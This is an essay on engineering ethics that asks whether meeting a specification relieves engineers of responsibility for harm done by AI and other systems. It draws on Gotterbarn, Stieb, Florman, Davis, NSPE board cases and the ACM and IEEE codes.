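# Whether Meeting the Specification Discharges an Engineer's Duty for What an AI System Does

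## What it means to meet a specification, and what kinds of duty are in question

A specification is a description of what a system must do, which engineers use to build and test it. Bridges and payroll programs have specifications, and AI systems have them in a looser sense. An AI system can meet its specification and still hurt people, for example by missing an illness or giving dangerous advice to someone who trusts it. People in engineering ethics and in law disagree about what the individual engineers who built it then owe, and whether it is enough to have built what somebody asked for.

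Engineers verify that a finished system matches its specification and validate that it serves its real purpose safely. NASA's systems engineering guidance treats these as separate steps. Engineers first establish that they built the product right by checking it against every "shall" statement in the requirements, generally in a controlled environment. Then they establish that they built the right product by testing it in realistic conditions with typical users. Products sometimes pass verification and fail validation, and NASA warns that this can lead to a redesign, a negotiation with the customer or a cancelled project. Its main advice is to work out early, with the people who will operate the product, how they intend to use it. NASA counts "other interested parties" alongside the customer, but a patient or a passer-by would not obviously be included in those early discussions.

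### Written, intended, tested

When someone reports that a system "met the specification", they may mean that it does what someone wrote down, does what someone intended, or passes someone's tests. An invented case shows how much these can differ.

A hospital wants a model to sort arriving patients and requires only that it detect at least 95% of those who are ill. The engineers test the model on 1,000 ill patients. It detects 950 of them, exactly 95%, so it passes. But 50 of the 1,000 patients have unusual symptoms, and the model detects only 10 of those 50, or 20%. It detects 940 of the other 950, or nearly 99%.

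The requirement leaves room for worse. The overall rate is a weighted average, and the unusual group makes up only 5% of it:

overall rate = 0.05 × (rate in the group) + 0.95 × (rate among everyone else)

A model that detected every case outside the group and none within it would score 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1, or 95%, and would also pass. A model that flagged every person would pass as well, because the hospital set no limit on false alarms.

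The model does what the hospital wrote but almost certainly not what it intended, because no hospital would want a triage model to miss four in five patients of a particular kind. The test result also holds only for patients who resemble the first 1,000. Suppose a second hospital installs the model, and 100 of every 1,000 ill patients there have the unusual symptoms. At the same rates, the model would detect 20 of those 100 and about 891 of the other 900, or roughly 91% overall, so the same model would fail the same requirement.

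AI researchers have their own terms for these gaps. In 2018 Ortega and Maini, of DeepMind, distinguished the ideal, design and revealed specifications, and DeepMind researchers used the terms again in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, namely that the mug arrives in time and nothing breaks. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls the three wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

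These terms fit the triage case only roughly. A system does what people intended when its revealed specification agrees with the ideal one. But "what somebody wrote" covers both the hospital's 95% requirement, which is a condition for accepting the model, and the design specification, which is whatever the engineers put into training. The two may have little to do with each other. A test only samples the revealed specification.

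### What serves as the specification of a trained model

When ordinary software disagrees with its specification, programmers normally correct the program, according to *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022), though sometimes the specification is wrong and they revise that instead. For a trained model, it is less clear what counts as the authoritative specification. At least four things partly fill that role: the training objective, a document describing intended behavior, the scores the model must reach in evaluation, and the user's instruction. None of them covers all of the model's behavior.

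The training objective is a formula that scores the model's output, and training consists of adjusting the model's internal numbers until the score improves. Rudner and Toner point out that designers can usually write down only a simplified proxy for what they want. They give the example of a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' resumes. Amazon trained it on the resumes of people it had hired before, so the working goal became "find people like those" in place of "find good people", and the tool learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". (How far Amazon ever used it is unclear.)

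A correct objective does not guarantee good behavior either. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, though it had never been rewarded for following, and it collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. This can happen because two versions of a model can score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and the training score is no basis for choosing between them. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples, though not the sphere case, to show this effect, so their paper is poor evidence of how often it happens.

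A behavior document states in ordinary language how a model should act. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 405 rules from it and confirmed five pairs that no answer could satisfy together. In one case, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user did not request, and another requires code that runs. Five conflicts among 405 rules is not many, but Xie and colleagues were looking for contradictions, and their method does not detect situations that the document never mentions.

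Readers can also disagree about what such a document requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the full Model Spec of the time and had them judge whether answers from OpenAI's models complied. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. In some cases, answers that took very different approaches all passed, so knowing that an answer would pass was not enough to predict its approach. The researchers chose requests that forced a choice between two good values, so the judges would probably disagree less about answers to everyday requests.

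Evaluation thresholds are the scores a model must reach before its makers release it or a customer accepts it, such as the hospital's 95%. NASA notes that a test produces data at discrete points under controlled conditions. An engineer who has loaded a steel beam to ten tonnes and to twelve can still be confident about eleven, because beam theory predicts how the beam behaves between those loads. The triage model's engineers have no comparable theory for using its results on the patients they tested to predict how it will perform on others. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use.

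The remaining kind of specification is the user's instruction, which for a general-purpose model is often the only one that mentions the task at hand. Even when users know exactly what they want, the model's behavior can vary with the wording of the request, the output format they ask for and the tools the model has permission to use. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) discusses this weakness as "specification fragility". Companies that build on a model have a similar difficulty with system prompts, the standing instructions they place ahead of the user's messages. Models do not follow these consistently, especially in long conversations, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) concludes that auditors must test what the prompts do as well as read them.

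### Moral, professional and legal duty

An engineer whose AI system met its specification and then hurt someone may have failed in a moral, professional or legal duty, and failing in one does not imply failing in the others.

Moral duty applies to anyone. Merel Noorman's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012, revised 2023) gives three conditions that most philosophers accept for holding a person morally responsible: the person helped to cause the outcome, could have known that it might follow, and was free to act otherwise. In the triage case, most of the argument would be about knowledge. One engineer might have broken the results down by symptom and seen the 20%. Another might have had the data and never looked. A third might have had no record of symptoms, and so no way to find the group. The three engineers do not seem equally blameworthy, even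 though they shipped the same model.

Responsibility also covers more than blame after the event. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated role-responsibility, the duties that come with a person's position, from three other senses: causal responsibility, liability for a harm, and the capacity to understand and control one's conduct. Role-responsibility applies before anyone is hurt, so one can ask what the triage engineers' job included while they were still developing the model, even if no patient ever comes to harm.

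Professional duty is what a person takes on by practicing as an engineer. Schultz-Bergin, in *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, argues that professions demand more of their members than law or ordinary morality does, because the public has to trust expertise it cannot check. In engineering codes, the central statement of this duty is the paramount clause, which puts public safety, health and welfare before the interests of client and employer. Schultz-Bergin reads the clause mainly as a rule about how engineers should reason when they exercise judgment, and thinks it binds practicing engineers whether or not they belong to the society that wrote the code. Someone who thinks a code binds only the society's members would reject that last claim.

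Legal duty is what a court or regulator can enforce. A professional is negligent if they fall below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects. A California court in 1953 set that level at the service "ordinarily provided by other normally competent practitioners" in the same field, place and circumstances, so courts hear from other practitioners before they decide. If competent developers of medical models routinely check results for separate groups of patients, the triage engineers who skipped the check would probably be found negligent. If hardly anyone does so yet, they may have a good defense. Legal and moral duty can differ here, because the engineer who happened to see the 20% and kept quiet might meet the customary standard and still have done something wrong.

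Laws can have the same defect as the hospital's requirement. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a loophole. Its missiles would enter an orbital path but come down on their target before completing a circuit, so under the treaty's wording they were never "in orbit". *The governance misspecification problem* gives this example and applies the distinction between ideal, design and revealed specifications to legal rules. An engineer who obeys such a rule to the letter may do little about the danger that led people to write it.

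Each kind of duty can fall on a company, an individual, or both. The company signs the contract, sells the product and usually pays when a court awards damages. An individual engineer controls much less, but may know something that nobody else in the company knows. Schultz-Bergin retells the story of Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the January 1986 launch, Lund and the company's engineers recommended against it. They had hardly tested the boosters' O-ring seals below 40°F, and they expected near-freezing temperatures at lift-off. Lund's boss told him to think like a manager. Lund then approved the launch, and seven astronauts died.

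Lund is responsible for that approval even though Thiokol is too. The philosopher John Ladd argued that one person's being responsible never shows that others are not. People often act as if it did, and the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn complained about designers who blame their clients for inadequate specifications. Two views of what an individual engineer owes differ on whether designers are ever right to do this.

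On the compliance view, an engineer who competently builds what the specification requires has done their duty. Others, such as the client, employer or regulator, are responsible for what they asked for.

On the wider-duty view, an engineer also owes care to the people a system affects, regardless of the specification, so the job includes looking out for harm that the client did not think to rule out as well as building what the client asked for.

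## An X-ray stand and a missile launcher that did what was asked

In *Informatics and Professional Responsibility*, Gotterbarn (2001) argues for the wider-duty view with two short stories about machines that did what the client wanted and killed someone. Gotterbarn says both stories are real.

In one case, a client asked a programmer for software to raise and lower a large X-ray device on a vertical pole above the patient's table. The device had to stop at various fixed heights, the lowest at the table top. The programmer wrote and tested the software, and it moved the device accurately to every height. After installation, a technician took an X-ray, told the patient to get off the table, and set the device to table-top height. The patient had not heard. Someone later found the patient dead between the device and the table.

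In the other case, a government ordered an anti-aircraft missile launcher that a soldier could fire from the shoulder. The specification required it to destroy a particular type of attack helicopter at 1,000 yards with 97% efficiency, and the launcher did better than that. But it occasionally overheated, and the burns killed the person holding it. The government refused to make the final payment, and the contractor sued. The contractor's owners said they were not responsible for the deaths, because the launcher was "in full compliance with the specifications given to them by the user". Gotterbarn does not report how the court ruled.

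Neither story is much use as history, because Gotterbarn gives no reference for the X-ray stand or the launcher and names no manufacturer, hospital, court or date. He does cite a magazine article for a prisoner who slipped out of an electronic anklet, and a book for a shooting by French police who had relied on a wrong computer report. Most of what people argue about the X-ray stand and the launcher would hold even if both cases were invented, but they are not evidence of how often such things happen.

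The launcher is also a less clear test of the two views than the X-ray stand. Gotterbarn attributes the overheating to a software error. The compliance view excuses only engineers who do competent work, so someone who holds it could also condemn the contractor for a bug that burned the user to death. The 97% requirement did have the same weakness as the hospital's 95%, since a launcher that destroyed every helicopter and killed every soldier who fired it would have met it. But Gotterbarn mentions no bug in the X-ray stand, which killed the patient by doing exactly what the client had asked for.

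### Puzzles, blame and excuses

Gotterbarn thinks the trouble starts with how universities train programmers. An exercise such as finding the least common multiple of a set of numbers is finished once the student finds the right answer. He compares this to solving a crossword, which leaves the solver with no further duty. Programmers who carry this habit into their jobs treat the client's request as the whole problem. If asked to move an X-ray device to certain heights, they can solve that problem correctly without considering the patient.

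Some evidence suggests that developers think this way. The developers interviewed for *This is Just a Prototype* (2020), a study of ethics in startup-like software projects, felt most responsible for things like finding bugs and meeting project goals. They voiced ethical concerns as the interviews went on, but these concerns did not affect how they worked.

Gotterbarn says that when people ask who is responsible for an accident, they usually mean who is to blame. He calls this the malpractice model. Under it, people blame whoever caused the event just before the harm, which in the X-ray case would be the technician, and everyone else then feels excused.

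The person at fault naturally replies that other people failed too. Gotterbarn illustrates this with an accounting system for the government of "NewLand". Jim, a manager who did not know the clerks' daily procedures, approved the requirements. Fred, a consultant, worked from what Jim told him, and Fred's engineer Joanne designed the screens. The system passed its acceptance test, but the order of the fields did not match the paper forms, so the clerks had to switch back and forth between screens to enter a single form. They complained until management brought back the old, wasteful system. Joanne could say that nobody had given her the forms and that getting them was not her job. She could add that Fred should have understood the task better and that Jim should have involved the clerks.

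All of that may be true, but Gotterbarn objects to listing several people who each failed and then concluding that none of them is responsible. This is a version of the problem of many hands, where a group is responsible for a harm but no single member seems to be.

### Ladd's negative and positive responsibility

Gotterbarn takes the remedy from John Ladd, who distinguished negative from positive responsibility. Ladd thought that computers raised new kinds of ethical problems and, according to PhilArchive's abstract of his 1989 chapter, that philosophers would have to restructure their traditional categories to deal with them.

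Negative responsibility is about what exempts a person from blame or legal liability. The X-ray programmer could say in defense that the request did not mention patients, that the software worked, and that the technician did not check the table. Positive responsibility is about what a person ought to do, given that their work will affect others. In this case, it concerns what the programmer should have done about people lying under a heavy moving machine. Like Hart's role-responsibility, it applies before anyone is hurt.

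Ladd also denied that a responsible person must be close to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that responsibility is more commonly "indirect and remote". So the programmer can be responsible even though the technician set the height. People can also be responsible to different degrees. Gotterbarn assigns Fred more of the responsibility for the NewLand failure because Fred knew how limited Jim's knowledge was.

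Control-X Medical's *User Manual* for an X-ray stand makes the operator responsible for patient safety while positioning the device. If responsibility is exclusive, this relieves the stand's designers of that duty. If Ladd is right, the operator and the designers are both responsible.

Gotterbarn then adds a duty that goes well beyond preventing injury. Plumbers must make sure that their work does not injure anyone, but they need not advise customers on how a new system might affect their business or quality of life. Gotterbarn thinks computing professionals do owe that kind of advice, as part of a "higher degree of care" for everyone their product affects. In Newland's case, he thinks the professional should even try to persuade senior management to bring back the new accounting system.

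### What the X-ray programmer could have done

Anyone who understood the request could have worked out, without medical training, that a device that comes down to the table top leaves no room for a patient lying there. The programmer would have found it harder to guess how technicians work, for example whether they can see the table from the controls, or how often they lower the device straight after taking an X-ray. But an hour with a technician would probably have been enough to find out.

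Gotterbarn suggests that the programmer might have required an extra confirmation before the device moved to the table top. That would have taken a few lines of code, but it may not have saved the patient. The technician had told the patient to get up and presumably believed the table was empty, so he or she might have sincerely but mistakenly confirmed that it was. People also get used to such messages. A technician who saw 30 patients a day for 250 days a year, and lowered the device after each one, would give 7,500 confirmations a year, and the table would be clear for practically all of them.

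Other measures would probably work better. The software could stop the device half a meter above the table and lower it further only while the technician holds down a button beside the table. If that takes ten extra seconds per patient, it adds five minutes to the technician's day. But someone has to buy and install the button, and the programmer cannot decide that alone. A sensor that stops the motor when the device touches something would help even if the technician was not looking, but would presumably cost more.

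The programmer could have added the weak protection without asking anyone, but the stronger ones needed the client's agreement and money. So the programmer's main duty, if there was one, was to notice the danger and tell the client about it, and the confirmation message mattered much less.

### Stieb's objections

Some philosophers think Gotterbarn asks far too much. Stieb (2008), in *A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, set out to defend programmers against ideals he considered vague, counterproductive and impossible. He complained that professionals would have to answer for an "undisclosed list" of undesirable events. Engineers can know when they have met a specification, but not when they have dealt with everything on a list they have never seen.

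Stieb also thought that positive responsibility would oblige programmers to satisfy social needs. People disagree about what those needs are, and nobody has the authority to impose their own version. The argument seems right about NewLand. The government should decide whether to keep a wasteful accounting system that the clerks can use, and it is hard to see why a software consultant should have a duty to reopen that decision. The argument is much less convincing about the X-ray stand, because no one needs a theory of social needs or special authority to know that the device should not come down while a patient is under it.

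The hospital's triage model falls somewhere between these. Setting it to miss fewer ill patients will usually cause more false alarms, which take up doctors' time that other patients need. The engineers have no obvious authority to decide how many false alarms are worth one extra detection, but they do not need that authority to tell the hospital that the model misses four in five patients with unusual symptoms.

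Stieb's other main charge is that Gotterbarn confuses efficient engineering with morally good engineering. One could say that the X-ray programmer was bad at the job rather than wicked or even thoughtless about other people, since anyone who writes software for heavy moving machinery ought to check what might be in the way. That is plausible, but it does not help the compliance view much. If competence includes asking who could be under the machine, a competent engineer already has to look beyond the specification, and the programmer who never asked is at fault on both views. The views differ on a programmer who does ask and is told by the client that the technicians will be careful and that there is no money for a button.

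Stieb also doubted that talk of positive responsibility changes how programmers work. Gotterbarn had made a claim that was easy to criticize, writing that the disasters at the start of his paper would clearly not have occurred if practitioners had adopted positive responsibility. One of these was a large telephone outage in 1991, which followed a change to three lines in a program of several million. Nobody tested the change because it seemed insignificant. Perhaps more responsible programmers would have tested it, but they might have thought it insignificant too. The developers in *This is Just a Prototype* had ethical concerns and carried on as before, which gives Stieb some support. Gotterbarn rejected Stieb's reading of his position in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2008), though his sentence about the disasters comes fairly close to that reading.

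### Florman on who should decide how safe is safe enough

Suppose the programmer asks for the button and the client refuses to pay. Samuel Florman, an engineer who wrote several books about the profession, would have said that engineers should not settle this. In passages collected in Florman's *Sampler*, he points out that engineers "do not make the laws" and "do not have the money". He says redundant safety features are expensive but not difficult to design. It would be easier for engineers if the public said that safety must come first whatever the cost, but the public does not say so.

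Someone has to choose between safety and the other things people want to spend money on, and Florman wanted much of that choice to be made through law and regulation. He saw hardly any room for a separate "engineering ethics" between the law and a person's own conscience. He defended regulation willingly. *Acute Analysis, Flawed Prescriptions*, a hostile review in Reason, recalls that when an Exxon advertisement showed the Statue of Liberty tangled in red tape, he replied that the red tape was holding her together. The reviewer objected that Florman ignored what voluntary institutions could do for safety, even though he had described how well voluntary standards worked in American manufacturing.

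Florman still wanted engineers to be idealistic. He recalled in an article for the engineering honor society Tau Beta Pi that he had once hoped for binding codes of ethics and meaningful licensing. But he worried that "social responsibility" would become a slogan, as "efficiency" and "progress" had before it. He also thought that "a system that relies upon heroism is neither stable nor efficient".

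The X-ray stand shows why this is probably the best case for the compliance view. If a regulator requires a hold-down button on every stand, no manufacturer can undercut the others by leaving it out, and the patient's safety no longer depends on which programmer got the job. And if the choice is between expensive sensors and more nurses, someone the public can hold to account should make it.

But the regulator has to know about the danger, and the programmer may be the first to see it. The public cannot choose how much risk to accept if nobody tells it about the risk, so Florman's argument gives engineers a reason to speak up. The argument also hardly applies to measures that cost almost nothing, such as a confirmation message, which engineers can add without consulting the legislature.

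### Davis on refusing as an engineer

The philosopher Michael Davis has a different answer for the programmer whose client refuses to pay. In *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) ask what would happen if engineers did not generally put public safety first. An engineer could still refuse dangerous work for personal reasons, but she "could not object as an engineer", and her employer could replace her with someone less troubled. The employer might even be right to treat her qualms as a defect, like a tendency to make mistakes.

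Suppose ten programmers could write the X-ray software, and the client wants it without the button. If only nine refuse, the client hires the tenth, the nine lose the work, and the patient is no safer. If all ten refuse, the client must pay for the button or do without the software. Each programmer might therefore want a shared code of conduct that binds all ten, because it spares them from choosing between their conscience and their job.

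Luegenbiehl and Davis describe a code as an unsigned contract between professionals. The obligation comes from claiming to be an engineer and benefiting from the claim. Davis says in *Ethics and engineering* that the profession never accepts "I didn't promise to follow the code" as a defense.

This answers part of Stieb's critique, because engineers have selfish reasons to want the rule, so the argument does not depend on altruism. It also partly answers Florman, since refusing takes less heroism when colleagues would refuse too. *Connecting to the Heart* cites Martin and Schinzinger's list of the purposes of engineering codes, which includes giving engineers "some group backing and even legal support". By contrast, an engineering student interviewed for *Antisocial Today and Also Always* (2026), a study of how students think about designing healthcare robots, promised to stand up for their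 beliefs if they met something unethical, because otherwise their life would have no purpose. That is admirable, but an employer could easily dismiss it as one person's feelings.

A code protects engineers in this way only if it has the right content and enough people follow it. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers' code of 1912 made the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation, so it would have given little support to an engineer who insisted on a button. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that a code most engineers ignored would be a "dead letter" and give no one a professional reason to obey it. They take the Thiokol engineers' advice against launching Challenger as evidence that engineers do put safety first, but it is only one example, and Lund overrode the advice. They also acknowledge that engineering societies generally do not enforce their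 codes, so an engineer who gives in risks little more than a bad conscience and other people's low opinion.

Whom such a code protects is also not always obvious. Luegenbiehl and Davis reject reading "the public" as everyone at once, because then a danger to children alone would not count. They also reject reading it as anyone at all, because then engineers could never build an airplane or a mountain tunnel. The X-ray patient should count on any sensible reading in between. The soldier with the launcher is a harder case, because he works for the client, as the Challenger astronauts did.

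The X-ray programmer may not have claimed to be an engineer. Davis himself has argued that software engineers are not strictly engineers, partly because they have their own code. His argument also protects people who have seen a danger and want to object. In Gotterbarn's account, the programmer never wanted to refuse anything and had not thought about who might be on the table, so a code would have helped only if it had told the programmer to find out.

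## Software that passed the current safety tests, and what the codes of ethics require

The X-ray programmer never learned of the danger, but the engineer in Case 96-4 of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) suspects that there may be one. His company and its clients would all save money if he kept quiet. The society's Board of Ethical Review wrote the case and ruled on it. According to NSPE (2026), the board has examined hypothetical cases since 1954 to show how the society's code of ethics applies, so its rulings carry no penalties.

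NSPE's *Software Design Testing* describes Engineer A, whose company makes software for facilities that affect public safety, such as nuclear plants and systems that control air and water quality. He has tested a new product extensively and found it safe under existing standards. But a standards organization is about to release new draft standards, and he knows the software may not meet them. He has proposed further tests, which would probably settle whether anyone uses the software at all. They would delay it by at least six months, cost the company significant money and put it behind its competitors. Utility customers would pay much higher rates in the meantime. Management wants to please its clients and protect jobs, but it also wants to be sure the software is safe, so it asks Engineer A whether he recommends more testing.

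The board ruled that Engineer A must explain why the software needs more testing and recommend that the company do it, so that the company can make an informed decision. The board agreed that the costs were important, but it thought they should be weighed "separate and apart" from what he recommends. In a later opinion it described this as a recommendation "based solely on technical finding". So if he thinks the software needs the tests, he must say so even if six months seems too long. The board also advised him to write a technical report on the results so far and the new testing procedure, and to make sure that his employer and its clients got clear and accurate information.

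This is a fairly modest duty. Engineer A does not have to resign, warn the public, or refuse to release the software. The ruling does not cover what he should do if the company reads his report and decides to skip the tests. The board did cite a clause that requires engineers whose judgment is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". But nobody has overruled Engineer A by the end of the case.

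The board also asked whether the engineer was obliged to tell his company the reasons for "needed additional testing". That question is easy, because if the software needs the testing, an engineer whose employer asks for advice can hardly say anything else. The difficult question is how much testing is enough, and the board left that to each engineer's "reasonable professional judgment".

Florman would probably have liked the ruling, since the engineer gives technical advice and someone else decides how much to spend on safety. But he wanted the public to make that decision through law. Here a company with its own money at stake makes it, and the people who live near the nuclear plant are not given the report.

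### When the final tests fail

An older case shows what the board expects when the evidence is worse. A manufacturer was developing a fully automated mass transit system, and the assembly failed its final tests. The engineer in charge told his superiors, who said they would ship it anyway to meet the contract and would not tell the client about the failure. He objected, but they shipped it.

The board held that the engineer had to do more. According to NSPE's account of the ruling, he should first try every avenue of appeal inside the company. If that fails, he should tell his employer what he intends to do, then inform the client and the responsible authorities. Public safety takes priority over his duty to keep the company's affairs confidential.

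Unlike the transit engineer, who had a failed test to report, Engineer A has only a reason to doubt a test that the software passed. If he ran the new tests, found a dangerous fault and watched the company ship the software regardless, the transit ruling would apply to him fairly directly. This gives the company an incentive not to run the tests, because without them there is no failure to report. If the company rejects Engineer A's recommendation, his duty to go further seems to depend on whether running a nuclear plant on software with an open question about its safety already endangers life. That is arguable either way, and the board did not have to decide it.

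### Helping to write the specification for a self-driving car

The board returned to Case 96-4 in Case 16-5, which concerns self-driving cars. NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* describes the case, in which another Engineer A is a licensed consultant on a car manufacturer's risk assessment team. The team has to recommend what the car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. The car could hit a telephone pole and seriously injure some passengers, or protect them by hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, who might die.

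The manufacturer has no finished product to compare with a specification yet, and the engineer is helping to decide what the specification will be. The board held that he must participate fully in the team's work, state any safety concerns clearly, and look for technical ways to reduce the risks. If necessary, he should propose further study before anyone uses the system. As in Case 96-4, the board did not discuss what he should do if the company declines.

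The board then answered the crash question itself, saying the engineer must state that the vehicle's prime ethical obligation is to minimize harm "to affect the least number of persons". That would be a bad requirement. Suppose hitting the pole would break the legs of three passengers and avoiding it would kill one pedestrian. A car that minimized the number of people affected would kill the pedestrian. The board presumably meant that the car should do the least harm overall, but an engineer who followed that wording exactly would build a car that met its specification and did something the board would surely condemn.

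### What the codes require of someone approving a design

NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* puts the paramount clause first. It also allows engineers to approve only documents that conform to "applicable standards", and forbids them to complete, sign or seal plans or specifications that don't. If a client or employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. Neither rule would have stopped Engineer A from approving his software, because an unreleased draft standard is not yet applicable.

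An earlier NSPE rule, which the society quotes alongside the transit case, had nearly the same wording but barred engineers from sealing plans "not of a design safe to the public health and welfare". The current rule replaces safety with conformity to standards as the test. That makes it easier to apply, since an engineer can check a design against a standard but could argue endlessly about whether it is safe. It also brings the duty to withdraw closer to the compliance view. The paramount clause still covers a dangerous design that conforms, but it does not require the engineer to withdraw.

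The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society approved in 1999, has a stricter rule about approval. Under clause 1.03, engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe ...", and does not diminish quality of life or privacy, or harm the environment. Meeting the specification is only one of these conditions, so the compliance view is hard to reconcile with this clause.

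Another clause makes engineers partly responsible for the specification itself. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, a 2025 paper on measuring students' attitudes, quotes it in an index item, adapted from the code, on ensuring that specifications "satisfy the users' requirements". The X-ray patient was arguably not a user, but clause 1.03 would still cover them.

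Clause 1.03 might also require more of Engineer A than NSPE's board did. He generally believes that his software is safe, but that belief seems less well-founded when he knows of a test that could well cast doubt on it and has not run it. If so, he should recommend the test and also withhold his approval until someone runs it. A defender of the company could reply that a test still in draft is not yet "appropriate". A developer on a large team may never have to approve anything, in which case the clause has little effect.

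Stieb's complaint about an undisclosed list applies here too. It is much harder for an engineer to form a well-founded belief about whether a program will diminish quality of life, which could mean almost anything, than about whether an X-ray stand will crush someone. The code softens this by requiring engineers to follow its clauses "as appropriate", but they still have to work out when a clause is appropriate.

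In *The Public Is the Priority*, Gotterbarn and Miller (2009) apply the code to a better-documented case than the X-ray stand. In August 2000, technicians at a cancer hospital in Panama City changed how they used the software that calculated radiotherapy treatments. By late March 2001, 28 patients had received too much radiation, and Gotterbarn and Miller report that the change contributed to 17 deaths. The technicians could enter data about the shielding blocks in several ways, but the program automatically checked the data for only some of them. It produced a treatment plan every time, and plans based on unchecked data looked just like those based on checked data.

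The manufacturer had disclaimed responsibility in writing and told users to validate every result. The hospital failed to verify the treatment times the program calculated. Gotterbarn and Miller say the software could perform its required function, but they still hold the developers partly responsible, writing that true professionals "are not guns for hire merely implementing a client's requests".

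The danger seems to have been foreseeable. The program apparently already contained algorithms that could have recognized the dangerous plans, but did not run them consistently. There was also a precedent in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with confusing data entry that killed or seriously injured six patients in 1985 and 1986. A developer who knew about the algorithms and the Therac-25 could hardly have had a well-founded belief that an unchecked plan was safe.

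Engineers who find a serious violation of the 1999 code should first raise it with the people involved. If doing so is clearly impossible, counterproductive or dangerous, they should report it to the authorities. Gotterbarn and Miller admit that the consequences for someone who does this "might be catastrophic".

ACM also has a general code for everyone in computing, revised in 2018, which comes closest to addressing the compliance view directly. It states that people can cause harm while carrying out their assigned duties, and it requires those responsible to undo or reduce the harm as far as they can. It also calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often as people use it, or not deploy it. That rule would help with the triage model, which passes at the first hospital and fails at the second.

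The 2020 revision of IEEE's code of ethics requires members to put the safety, health, and welfare of the public first, much as NSPE's code does. Members also promise to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. The code does not mention specifications.

### Who has to follow them

NSPE addresses its code to individual engineers. A note at the end says that working within a company does not excuse anyone from following the code, and that NSPE members should endeavor to live up to it. The code specifies no penalty, but an engineer who ignores it might still answer to a state licensing board, which has its own rules.

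The computing codes are meant for a wider audience. Gotterbarn and Miller describe the 1999 code as belonging to the whole profession rather than to one society. When ACM was revising its general code, the drafters wrote in Communications of the ACM that its principles apply to computing professionals whether or not they belong to ACM, with one exception. They also called its guidance aspirational. IEEE's code, by contrast, is a pledge by its members.

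None of the three codes is strongly enforced. Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that ACM and IEEE have no formal sanction beyond expelling a member. In most countries nobody needs a license to write software, so an expelled member can go on working. If Davis is right, developers who never joined either society still have the duty, but neither society can sanction them for neglecting it.

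### What engineering societies have said about AI

NSPE last revised its code in July 2019. Its ethics board has since ruled on AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, but the case concerns an engineer who uses AI, not one who builds it. An environmental engineer has an unfamiliar AI tool draft plans for groundwater infrastructure and gives them only a cursory review. The client finds that dimensions are misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations are missing. The board did not object to the tool, but it ruled that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep control of the design work. It said AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's.

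British civil engineers got a new code in April 2026. Their professional institution says it gives specific guidance on how members should maintain integrity and accountability when using technologies such as AI (ICE, 2026). It too seems to be mostly about using the tools.

These rules may matter to AI developers anyway, because many now use AI to write software. Jan Gogoll, in an interview with the German research institute bidt, argues that coding assistants make developers' ethical responsibility more important. The assistants suggest code without accounting for where people will use it, so developers write less and spend more time checking and choosing. That makes clause 1.03 more relevant, since approving software becomes a larger part of the job. Developers may also find it harder to form a well-founded belief about code they did not write.

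### Whether reading a code changes decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The professionals had at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the rest that its culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full one. Every participant then read 11 scenarios, many based on questions that programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

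Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, participants had to say, in effect, whether they would write software to evade a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) said they would, compared with 21 of the 56 in the control group (38%).

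The groups were small. A rough calculation from the numbers gives a 95% confidence interval from 13 percentage points fewer willing developers among those who saw the code to 24 points more, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants also only said what they would do. The study is good evidence that a quick look at a code does not greatly change people's decisions, but it provides little evidence about a code that people study for years or that an employer enforces.

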